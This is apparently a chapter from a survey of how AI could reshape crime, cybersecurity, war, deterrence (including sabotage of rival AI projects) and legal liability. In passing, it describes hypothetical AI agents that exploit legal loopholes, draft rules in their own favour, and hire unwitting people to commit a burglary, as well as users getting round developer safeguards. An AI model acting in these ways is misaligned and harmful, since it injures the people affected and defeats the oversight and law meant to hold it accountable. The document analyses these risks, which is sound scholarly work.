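The invasion model works in a similar way. In one example, a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of the attacker's troops, and only troops in excess of twice the defender's strength at a point get through. If each side has one unit, the defender puts a tenth of a unit at each point, and the attacker sends everything to one point and gets 0.8 of a unit through. If each side has two units, the attacker fills two points and gets 1.2 units through. If each side has five, the defender has half a unit at every point, and the attacker can't fit enough troops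 into any of them to break through.

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, a fully defended point must withstand attack. Second, the defender must be able to defend every point fully if it spends enough. Third, at lower spending, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps. Fourth, the attack must fail if it fails at every point, but success at a single point must be enough to do real damage.

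Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors get in one another's way and the defender can't pack them closely enough to block every missile. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting its missile, an average of two missiles get through when each side fires ten, and 20 get through when each side fires 100, so growth in both arsenals keeps helping the attacker. Defensive drones can hover and take on several attackers in turn, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible but far from certain that these drones could eventually fill the airspace around a target.

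The hacking model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that no new flaws appear during the search. The first assumption is pessimistic if both sides use the same AI model, because they will tend to find the same flaws. The second is optimistic. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove that defenders can eventually block every attack in a fixed, finite set if they always have some chance of finding each one, their repairs work and later updates don't undo those repairs. If the set keeps growing, they will still eventually block any particular attack, but they may never have all of them blocked at the same time.

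*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 blog post, applies similar reasoning to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It estimates that this model, together with earlier tools, found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, such a high discovery rate doesn't necessarily help defenders. If both sides independently find 75 flaws out of 100, the attacker has about 19 that the defender missed, twice as many as when each side found ten. The defender does much better if it searches first, or if the attacker's tools find mostly the same flaws.

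Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. The post expects AI to favour defenders in the long run but predicts a difficult 2026 and 2027, because a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and many devices rarely or never get updates. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* likewise predicts more danger in the short term, then an advantage for defenders who use AI. The post expects attackers to keep their advantage in breaking into live networks, however, especially those of small organisations that were never worth a human hacker's time.

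The result depends on both sides investing, and small organisations are also the least likely to match an attacker's investment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders in critical sectors find AI tools hard to adopt because there are no standard ways to assure their quality, a constraint attackers don't face. A hospital with old software and no security team could remain for years in the part of the curve where growth helps the attacker.

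Lohn (2026) is more hopeful about layered defences in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*. If each layer fails 43 per cent of the time and an attacker must get through all of them, every added layer lets the defender withstand about 2.3 times as many attempts (1 ÷ 0.43) at the same risk. Seventeen more layers would make up for a millionfold increase in attacks. This holds only if the layers fail independently, which they often don't in fraud. For example, a caller who persuades a victim to lie to the bank gets past the victim's caution and the bank's questions through the same conversation.

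Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing to future work, and their conditions only partly fit it. Nobody can permanently fix a person's judgment the way a company can fix a program. But a bank can delay all unusual transfers from its accounts, which comes much closer to defending every point of attack.

### When a few people can harm many

Becker's model assumes that offenders want to avoid punishment. The threat of punishment doesn't deter someone who expects to die in an attack, so writers on mass violence put more emphasis on prevention than on deterrence.

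Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum argue in *The Future of Violence* (2015) that networked computers, biotechnology and robotics give individuals destructive power that used to belong to states. These technologies also leave everyone more exposed, since an attacker no longer has to be nearby. Wittes and Blum argue that security does not always come at the expense of liberty. Some surveillance may protect liberty, because people who fear anonymous attackers are not free either.

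Vanda Felbab-Brown and Diana Paz García make a related argument about labour in the Brookings essay. Synthetic drugs have already cut the number of workers needed to make drugs from tens of thousands to hundreds, and some Brazilian gangs print high-powered rifles. Felbab-Brown and Paz García expect attackers to sabotage cars and household appliances remotely. They also see limits, because armed groups will still want havens beyond the reach of the police, access to coasts, and control of minerals and energy. In its summary of the essay, Small Wars Journal's *The New Battlespace* (2026) suggests that cartels will combine local territory with income earned remotely.

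Ten people with drones may do only what a thousand did before, at lower cost, so a smaller gang isn't necessarily more destructive. It is harder for police to infiltrate, though, because fewer people know the plan and could inform on it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines terrorists' past use of technology and concludes that AI may empower individuals, but probably less than pessimists fear.

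In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument to its extreme. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far they have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a nuclear bomb that anybody could make from household materials. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve its collective problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use any weapon.

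The case for preventive policing rests mostly on the number of potential attackers. If one person in ten million would use the household bomb, a world of eight billion has 800 such people. Police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and human officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

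If such a system wrongly flagged one person in 10,000, officers would have to investigate 800,000 innocent people along with the 800 dangerous ones. Herley's fraudsters have the same problem with false alarms when they look for rare victims among the many people who would never pay.

Bostrom doesn't claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he warns that mass surveillance could entrench a tyranny. The argument for surveillance is strongest if a future technology makes possible a weapon that is easy to make and impossible to defend against. If a weapon needs a rare ingredient, governments can control the ingredient without watching everyone. For an engineered disease, vaccines and checks on companies that sell DNA might prevent most of the harm. Trends in AI capabilities don't show whether such a technology exists, so the hypothesis is a much better reason to prepare for strong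 surveillance than to build it now.

### If the state could punish nearly every offence

Mass surveillance built to prevent catastrophes could also catch people who drop litter. In Becker's model, the best policy minimises the sum of the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. This explains why states have never caught every offender, since beyond some point another conviction costs more than it saves.

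AI would lower the cost of catching and convicting offenders. Becker cites an estimate from the 1960s that wages and salaries made up 85 to 90 per cent of police spending. If software can watch the cameras, read the bank records and prepare the case file, each conviction becomes much cheaper, and it makes sense to convict a larger share of offenders. Fingerprinting and wiretapping had a similar effect on a smaller scale.

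Crime could fall a long way if detection became certain. If the fine for an illegal turn is £200 and police catch one driver in 20, the turn costs a driver £10 on average. With certain detection, it would cost £200. Offences that people commit in anger or while drunk would probably fall less, because those offenders aren't considering their chance of being caught.

Michael Rich's *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013) considers technology that prevents an offence altogether, such as a car that won't start if it detects alcohol in the driver's body. This prevents injuries from drunk driving without sending anyone to prison. But the driver also can't choose to obey the law, or break it in an emergency and explain why to a court afterwards.

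One objection to total enforcement is that legislators wrote today's laws expecting the police to miss most offences. The £200 fine is high partly because so few drivers pay it. Legislators could cut it to £10, which would leave the average cost of a turn unchanged. Prison sentences are harder to adjust. Suppose a country has 100,000 burglaries a year and 5 per cent of them lead to a conviction, which makes 5,000 convictions. If better detection raised the conviction rate to 90 per cent and cut burglaries by four-fifths, to 20,000, there would be 18,000 convictions. Unless sentences became much shorter, the country would need far more prison places for burglars.

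Total enforcement would also remove discretion, such as a police officer's freedom to let off a driver who is rushing a child to hospital. Becker's model still allows some such exceptions. If detection were free and the only punishment were a fine equal to the harm done, people who gained more than the fine from breaking a rule would break it and pay, as the driver would. This works for parking but not for offences that carry prison, and it favours the rich, to whom a fine matters less.

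Defenders of automation answer that human discretion is often unfair. Officers may let off people who resemble them and stop people who don't, whereas a machine can apply the same exceptions to everybody. A legislature could also write tolerance into the system, much as baseball's automated umpire is designed to make calls that differ from the written rule. But legislators would have to anticipate exceptions that an officer at the roadside can make on the spot.

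Disobedience is harder to program into automated enforcement. Kolt's worry about civil disobedience also applies to quiet lawbreaking. Where gay relationships were illegal, couples who broke the law in private showed their friends and families that the ban was pointless, and some of those people later helped to repeal it. If the police had caught every couple in the first week, friends and families would have had much less chance to see this. Supporters of strict enforcement can argue that voters would repeal a bad law faster if it affected everyone, including legislators' friends. That is plausible for speed limits, which most drivers break, but much less so for laws aimed at a minority, because most voters would never be affected by them.

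The officials who use these tools also need oversight. A state could monitor them with the same tools, record every search of the data, and give an independent court or the political opposition access to those records. Corrupt officers would then face the same near-certain detection as burglars. In Becker's terms, however, whoever controls the system can set their own chance of conviction to zero, and near-total enforcement against everyone else makes them much harder to remove.

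## Strategic theory of how AI could change war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that the lack of an authority above states isn't enough to explain war, though many scholars have treated it as the basic cause. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so they would do better to agree beforehand on a deal that reflects the likely result. A theory of war therefore has to explain why states fail to find or keep such a deal. Most strategic arguments about AI are claims that it would make those failures more or less common.

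### The bargaining model

Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a province. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Whoever wins, A loses c₁ and B loses c₂ by fighting, both measured relative to the value of the prize. A can expect p − c₁ from fighting, so it accepts any share larger than that. B can expect 1 − p − c₂, so it will let A have anything up to p + c₂. Both sides do better than war under any division that gives A a share between those two values.

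Such a range exists as long as leaders don't enjoy gambling and can divide the prize. A throne is hard to divide, but states can usually add money or concessions on other matters to the deal. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really problems of trust. Two rivals could draw lots for a throne, for example, but each would have to trust the other to honour the result.

Fearon finds two main ways rational leaders can still end up at war. They may have secret information about their strength or determination and a reason to lie about it. Or they may see a good deal but not trust each other to keep it.

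To see how secrets cause wars, suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.7, while B puts A's chance at only 0.6.

| Situation | A accepts at least | B concedes at most | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War costs each side 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Robots cut the cost to 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.62 | No |
| The cost is 0.02, but both put A's chance at 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.67 | Yes |

A deal is possible only if the two sides' combined costs are at least as large as their disagreement, which is 0.1 in the first two rows. In this model, low costs make war more likely only if the sides also disagree about who would win, or if something else stops them from settling (last row). This qualifies the common claim that robot armies will make war more likely because fewer soldiers die. Robots also leave many costs in place, including ruined cities, lost trade and the risk of nuclear escalation. They would probably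 matter most in small wars over remote places, where soldiers' deaths are a large part of the costs.

Fearon illustrates disagreement about strength with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once, and Japan had better intelligence about both armies. Japan's government was willing to compromise, but it couldn't correct the Russians' mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining in detail how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

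AI could make secrets of this kind more common. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, satellites can show roughly how large a rival's data centres are, but it's far harder to find out which algorithms run in them. A rival's capabilities are also harder to judge when developers keep their best models for internal use.

### Better estimates and verification

AI could also reduce disagreements about who would win. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) see this as a possible benefit. Space War's *By 2040 artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* reports their view that more accurate intelligence could make nuclear rivals more stable. Less disagreement would move the two states in the example from the second row of the table to the third.

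How far AI would bring rivals' estimates together depends on why the estimates differ. If the rivals' analysts have the same facts but make different mistakes, better software should bring the estimates closer. If each side is hiding something, an AI that has access to only one side's secrets will reproduce the disagreement. Spying could reveal what the other side is hiding, but rivals would respond with better concealment.

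Thirty years after his original article, James Fearon returned to the subject in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He points out that military forecasters have almost no real test data, because each war happens only once. A government would therefore find it hard to tell whether its AI's forecasts were better than its generals', and AI could make it more confident without improving its information.

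Fearon also describes how AI-assisted hacking might discourage war. A government that can't be sure whether an enemy has hacked its weapons systems has less reason to trust its plan of attack. In the example, if this doubt lowered A's estimate from 0.7 to 0.6, A would accept 0.58 and a deal would be possible even at the lower cost of war. The effect disappears if one side can clean its own systems and still disable the other's.

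States that don't trust each other to keep a deal need a way to verify it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look alike, so inspectors would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. Miles Brundage is more hopeful about checks on the largest systems. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, so a country could account for how it used most of its computing power, which would leave little for a secret project.

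An AI inspector might make it easier to verify compliance while keeping code secret. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine software that examines the code in a data centre and reports only whether the operator is complying. A human inspector would remember what was in the code. The paper calls the idea speculative, and both governments would first have to agree that neither had tampered with the software.

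### Flash war

In Fearon's account, leaders weigh their options before they fight. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, worries that machines may leave them no time to do so. In Foreign Policy (2018), he warned of a "flash war", by analogy with stock market flash crashes, in which trading programs sell because prices are falling and so push prices down further. Regulators have installed circuit breakers that halt trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no equivalent.

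Such a war could escalate within seconds. For example, if the software on each side answers every volley with one twice as heavy, the tenth reply is 1,024 times as heavy as the first volley (2¹⁰). At two seconds per reply, that takes 20 seconds. But if one side doubles the fire it receives and the other replies at only 40 per cent, the fire falls by 20 per cent with each pair of replies and the clash dies down. Whether the fighting escalates therefore depends on how the two programs interact, and each government has tested only its own.

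In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre argued that commanders may know this and still hand over control under competitive pressure. He also asked whether an AI would have acted as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Petrov, a Soviet officer, received a computer warning of five incoming American missiles but treated it as a malfunction because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more.

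The danger varies with the weapon. Software can set the pace of an exchange of cyberattacks or a fight between drones a few hundred metres apart. A missile launched from another continent takes around half an hour to arrive, so making a decision in a second instead of a minute speeds up the conflict very little. Nuclear forces could still be drawn in indirectly, for instance if automated cyberattacks spread into a nuclear command network and looked like preparation for a first strike.

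Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Governments have often chosen to treat a deadly clash as a mistake, and they could still do so after a 20-second drone battle. But in the historical cases, human commanders usually needed hours or days to do what automated forces might do before a minister could respond.

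States could agree on safeguards to interrupt escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which states would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. It also cites the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Human control helps less if people simply approve what an AI system recommends, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment.

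### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Even leaders with plenty of time may attack if they believe that whoever strikes first will win. In Fearon's model, suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.5 if B does, and war costs each side 0.1. A can expect 0.7 from attacking, so it won't settle for less. B can expect 0.4 from attacking, so it won't settle for less than that, which leaves at most 0.6 for A. No division of the prize would satisfy both. In general, peace breaks down when the gain from striking first rather than second exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war.

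Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet their countries had held the same weapons and stayed at peace until then. He thinks such advantages more likely narrow the range of possible deals and so make other problems harder to solve.

Nuclear powers have kept the gain from a first strike small by hiding some of their weapons. Geist and Lohn, whose paper grew out of expert workshops at the research organisation RAND, examined two ways AI could weaken this protection by 2040. It could help find and target hidden weapons, or leaders could come to trust it as an adviser on whether to escalate. According to the paper's abstract on OODA Loop, even modest technical progress could make nuclear rivals less secure, partly because of how adversaries might perceive it.

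*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) discusses three ways AI could help an attacker carry out a disarming strike: finding and destroying all of a rival's launchers at once, disabling its command network, or shooting down the missiles it fires back. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who also wrote about the subject for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, conclude that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence.

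To destroy all of a country's nuclear launchers in a first strike, an attacker needs near-perfect reliability against each one. If the country has 200 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it's 82 per cent, which still leaves nearly a one in five chance that at least one survives to retaliate. This calculation assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently, but a single faulty sensor or false assumption could save dozens of launchers, and the attacker can't rehearse the strike to find such errors.

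The defender can also make the search harder. If it builds nine convincing decoys for every launcher, the attacker has 2,000 targets to hit. Fearon's 2025 chapter lists further options. A country can disconnect its nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, choose routes at random so that no analysis can predict them, or hide weapons on the seabed. If AI made the oceans transparent, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could use Lake Superior, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them. States could also get around missile defence by smuggling small bombs into a rival's cities.

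Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could upset the balance that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s. The argument is strongest if the leader can improve its sensors in months while its rival needs years to build decoys or submarines. But the leader also needs time to build and install sensors and missiles, and its rival may notice.

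The countermeasures have their own dangers. 80,000 Hours reports Winter-Levy and Lalwani's view that AI could spur arms races, riskier nuclear postures and dangerously short response times even if deterrence survives. Russian concern about American missile defence already seems to have contributed to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead long distances. Putting missiles on higher alert makes a country harder to disarm, but also makes it more likely to fire in response to a false alarm.

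### Sudden shifts of power

AI could also cause war by making a state expect to be much weaker soon. In a simple example, the disputed province yields an income of 1 a year for ten years, and war costs each side 1. A has an even chance of winning today, but AI will raise its chance to 90 per cent from next year. Each side can expect 4 from fighting now (half of ten, minus the cost), so both would do better with an equal split of the income, which would give them 5 each.

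But A can't commit to that split. Next year, B would expect to lose more from war than it gained (0.1 × 9 − 1), so A could demand all the remaining income and B would have to accept. The most A can credibly offer today is all of the first year's income, worth 1. B therefore attacks, even though both sides are rational and know each other's strength. Fearon explains that B fears the peace it would later have to accept, rather than a later invasion.

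Superintelligence is an extreme case because the shift in power could be fast and permanent. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives a probability above 50 per cent that a country developing it alone would gain a decisive advantage, after which no treaty partner could enforce an agreement against it. The paper suggests that AI lie detectors for leaders could make promises credible, as could a superintelligence that refuses to help its own government overpower other countries. Fearon's older remedy is for the rising state to give away part of the source of its strength. With AI, that could mean sharing its models with rivals, which would also give them a more dangerous technology.

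Fearon disputes the size of the shift in a 2025 chapter. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A richer country with better drones could still lose to one that cares more about the result. On this view, A's chance in the example would rise far less and the cost of war would be much higher. B stops attacking once war costs it more than 4.

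A government might still act on a false belief. Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for stability than what the technology can do. He adds that even frightened leaders need a reason to think an attack would help. China might instead prefer to let American companies reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, spy on them, and overtake the United States in using it.

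The contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far a rival has got, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed makes developers neglect safety and security. They could both be right, because Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, and companies and governments racing to win have good reasons to hide their progress.

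### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a way to prevent such a shift of power without a full-scale war. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate the world or might lose control of it. If every state expects sabotage, none has much reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

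The sabotage would escalate in steps, starting with spying on developers' messages and phones. Next would come hidden attacks that a company might mistake for bad luck, such as making chips fail more often or spoiling a training run. Open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants would follow, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep any conflict at the lower levels of escalation. They recommend that governments tell one another what would trigger each response, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. They advise against putting data centres underground, because this would raise suspicion, take three to five times as long as normal construction and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

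In the example of the province, a reliable threat of sabotage would keep A from reaching its 90 per cent chance, so B could safely wait. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that such an arrangement is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's project.

**Detection.** A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether the AI inside is designing its successor. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that proposals of this kind depend on some level of progress that rivals can detect and stop before superintelligence arrives. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that once AI takes over AI research, the final stage could last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give it months or years. They add that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence,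 with or without their proposal. That is true, but misreading a rival's progress does more damage if governments have already prepared to act on what they see.

**Red lines.** In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack. The proposed trigger for sabotage is AI research that no longer involves humans. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

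A weakness of this comparison is that everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, but the share of research that AI does can rise by a few percentage points at a time. Because people still set the priorities at companies such as OpenAI, it's hard to say when the work would stop counting as human research.

**Striking early.** Michael Mazarr of RAND makes the more basic objection that MAIM relies on the threat to attack first, whereas Cold War deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by attacking first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each government searches the other's AI programme for signs of danger. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better security could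 make covert sabotage fail, leaving missiles as the only threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM was never meant to work like nuclear deterrence. It stops a project before completion, so it doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out the sabotage. They think governments would attack threatening projects anyway, and that agreed steps and regular talks would make those attacks less likely to escalate. Mazarr sees little sign that Washington or Beijing currently thinks this way. If he is right, a public doctrine of sabotage could create the fear it is meant to manage.

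**The incentive to stop.** Critics at RAND also question whether the threat of sabotage would make a determined state stop, since it would be giving up an AI project that it could keep if the sabotage failed. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage would still slow the project, make it more expensive and push its developers towards less risky methods. The threat of more severe attacks could also give the state a stronger reason to stop, but those attacks are the most likely to start a war.

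Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep watching them, stay close in capability, and spread out or protect their own systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making the AI industry more resilient over trying to win the race or slow it down. Such resilience conflicts with MAIM, under which a well-protected data centre looks like a bid for dominance. Mazarr's plan works best if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as he expects. If one country could pull far ahead within months, its rival would gain little from protecting its own data centres.

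### RAND's five problems

War between states is only part of what governments have to plan for. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND identified five national security problems that AGI could cause, which Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented to a US Senate subcommittee:

1. A sudden "wonder weapon" gives the first country to develop it a decisive advantage.
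2. A broader change, for instance in economic strength, shifts the global balance of power.
3. People without expertise become able to develop weapons of mass destruction.
4. AI systems that act on their own threaten global security.
5. Relations between states become less stable.

Fearon considers wonder weapons and a shift in the balance of power too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He would put more effort into keeping weapons of mass destruction away from individuals and small groups, and some into reducing instability. He has no settled view on AI systems that act on their own. His ranking of these risks depends heavily on nuclear deterrence, which protects a country against invasion but does little against a terrorist with an engineered virus.

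NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) reports Mitre's warning that progress on one problem can make another worse, so governments can't tackle them one at a time. A crash programme to develop a wonder weapon first would give rivals a reason to attack it. Strict secrecy would help keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but it would also stop rival governments from seeing that a project was harmless.

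## Legal and political theory of courts, AI agents and state power

Judges, officials and soldiers carry out a state's decisions, and any of them can object, although theories of war usually treat the state as a single decision-maker. Legal and political theorists ask what would change if AI agents took over part of this work, and who would be accountable for what the agents did.

### Three roles for AI agents in the law

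Kolt expects AI agents to become subjects, users, makers and enforcers of law. In one example, a start-up founder gives three unsupervised agents the work of a small staff. One researches the market, another builds a prototype and the third writes a pitch for investors.

AI agents are subjects of law in practice, because their work can break it. An agent doing research may copy data from a website that forbids copying, and one writing a pitch may include sales forecasts optimistic enough to count as fraud. Punishment deters many human offenders, but the threat of deletion may not deter an agent, and developers have little commercial reason to build in penalties that could lose them business.

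Kolt therefore draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who described people who accept rules as standards for their own conduct, whether or not they expect punishment. An AI agent with that attitude might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. Without it, an agent told to make as much legal profit as possible could obey every tax rule to the letter and still find loopholes that no human accountant would understand. It is hard to make agents follow instructions reliably, and harder to tell whether an agent accepts the law or only behaves as if it did.

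The founder's AI agents rely on the law when they buy data under a contract or license a patent. Courts often settle contract disputes by asking what the parties meant, which is hard to answer if two agents negotiated the contract and no human on either side read it.

AI is also starting to write laws. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written. Kolt worries that because only a few companies make the leading models, the agent that drafts a statute and the agent that interprets it in court may have the same biases. An agent could also write rules in its own favour, such as looser restrictions on agents' cryptocurrency payments. If agents changed the rules faster than people could read them, nobody could be sure of obeying the law. Kolt argues that rules that adapt in real time would be a form of arbitrary power rather than law.

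### Whether an AI could be a judge

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh argues that courts should evaluate an AI judge by its opinions, regardless of how it produces them. If software regularly beat human judges when a panel compared their opinions without knowing who wrote them, Volokh writes in a passage that Kolt quotes, "we should in principle accept it as a judge". Litigants already have to rely on a human judge's written reasons, because nobody can inspect the judge's brain. An AI judge could also give a same-day decision to people who now wait years for one.

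This test can favour the wrong opinion, because a skilled lawyer can write persuasively for either side. It also compares opinions one at a time, which can hide errors that recur across cases. If three judges each decide 10 per cent of cases wrongly and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only 2.8 per cent of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Three copies of a model with the same error rate would tend to make the same errors, so the majority could still be wrong in nearly 10 per cent. The real difference is smaller, because human judges also share training and prejudices.

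In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman worry that automation would gradually change what people want from courts. Software is good at applying one standard to thousands of cases, and as courts rely on it more, legal values could shift from discretion and mercy towards uniformity. A housing court might stop asking why a tenant fell behind with the rent, because its software has nowhere to record a reason such as caring for a dying parent. Volokh's panel might not notice the shift, since its members' idea of a good opinion could be changing in the same way.

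But uniformity has value too. Two people who commit the same burglary can get very different sentences from different judges, and the one with the harsher judge has good reason to want more consistency. Whether more uniformity would be a loss depends on how much of the present variation comes from differences between cases and how much from differences between judges. The answer probably differs between parking fines and child custody.

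Other critics hold that even a perfectly accurate AI judge would lack legitimacy, because the state owes anyone it sends to prison a human who answers for the decision. No score on a test of accuracy or consistency would meet this objection. Having a human judge sign each decision might meet it, if the judge has time to disagree with the software. A judge who approves 200 AI drafts in an eight-hour day spends less than two and a half minutes on each.

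The legitimacy objection is strongest in criminal cases, where the defendant has no choice about being in court. Companies in a commercial dispute can already agree to accept a private arbitrator's decision, and it is hard to see why they shouldn't be free to choose a machine instead.

### Who is guilty when an agent hires the helpers

Criminal law also depends on someone being responsible for a decision, because a conviction for a serious crime usually requires a guilty mind as well as a guilty act. In a case like Krook's pyramid scheme, where an AI agent hires the helpers, it may be hard to find anyone who meets both requirements.

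Suppose an AI agent hires four people. The first photographs the back entrance of a jeweller's shop, and the second rents a van. The third, a locksmith, opens the door after the agent claims to represent the shop's owner. The fourth drives the van to the shop, collects some boxes and leaves them in a storage unit. Together they have burgled the shop, although each did what looked like an ordinary job.

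English law treats a person who unknowingly carries out somebody else's crime as an innocent agent. In Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave some of it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife. By the same reasoning, a driver hired for part of a crime is innocent if the job seemed genuine. A driver who knew the essential facts would be guilty, and Krook thinks a driver who suspected a crime and deliberately didn't ask might be too. Dividing the work makes it less likely that anyone knows enough to be guilty.

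If the user told the agent to burgle the shop, the user is guilty, just as the husband was. Chat logs could help prove this if the police can identify the user and obtain the logs. But a user who only asked the agent to make money did not intend a burglary.

A harder case arises when a user orders one crime and the AI agent commits a worse one. Krook relies on a rule that made accomplices liable for a further crime if they had foreseen it as possible, but the UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence that an accomplice intended to assist or encourage the further crime, so the user would be harder to convict than Krook suggests.

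The developer didn't intend a burglary either. It may have added no safeguards even after its own tests showed that the agent would plan one. But burglary requires intent, not just carelessness, so prosecutors would need a different offence. Common-law courts are also reluctant to punish a failure to act. If the user deliberately got around the developer's safeguards, the developer has a further defence.

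Krook sees a practical difficulty in punishing the agent itself, in addition to its lack of legal personhood. If a court shuts down one copy, the user can open a new chat window and start again. Banning the whole model would also stop every copy doing legitimate work. Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed grouping all of a user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation" with its own money. A court could then fine or bankrupt the corporation, however often the agents copied themselves.

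If the user only wanted money and the hired people suspected nothing, perhaps nobody is guilty. Krook considers five scenarios with four parties in each and reports that a party escapes liability in 9 of the 20 outcomes. That count overstates the gap in the law, because in five of the nine the party is the AI agent, which current law can't convict in any of the scenarios. Whether any human is guilty often depends on what the hired people knew.

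The law already accepts that some harm has no culprit, for example when a well-maintained car's brakes fail. The jeweller will mainly want compensation, which a civil court can order without finding a guilty mind. Krook suggests, among other things, adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971, which can make the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for harm even if the keeper was not careless. The user would be treated as the agent's keeper. But a user may have no way of knowing that an agent is dangerous until it does something dangerous, so legislators would have to decide whether such ignorance should be a defence.

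To assess developers' liability, Krook draws on an Australian doctrine that infers a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. Under this doctrine, a court could find a company reckless for releasing untested agents even if no individual employee was reckless. Krook also favours strict liability for AI that causes serious harm to the public. This would encourage developers to be careful, though they could object that years of research have not produced a model that nobody can trick.

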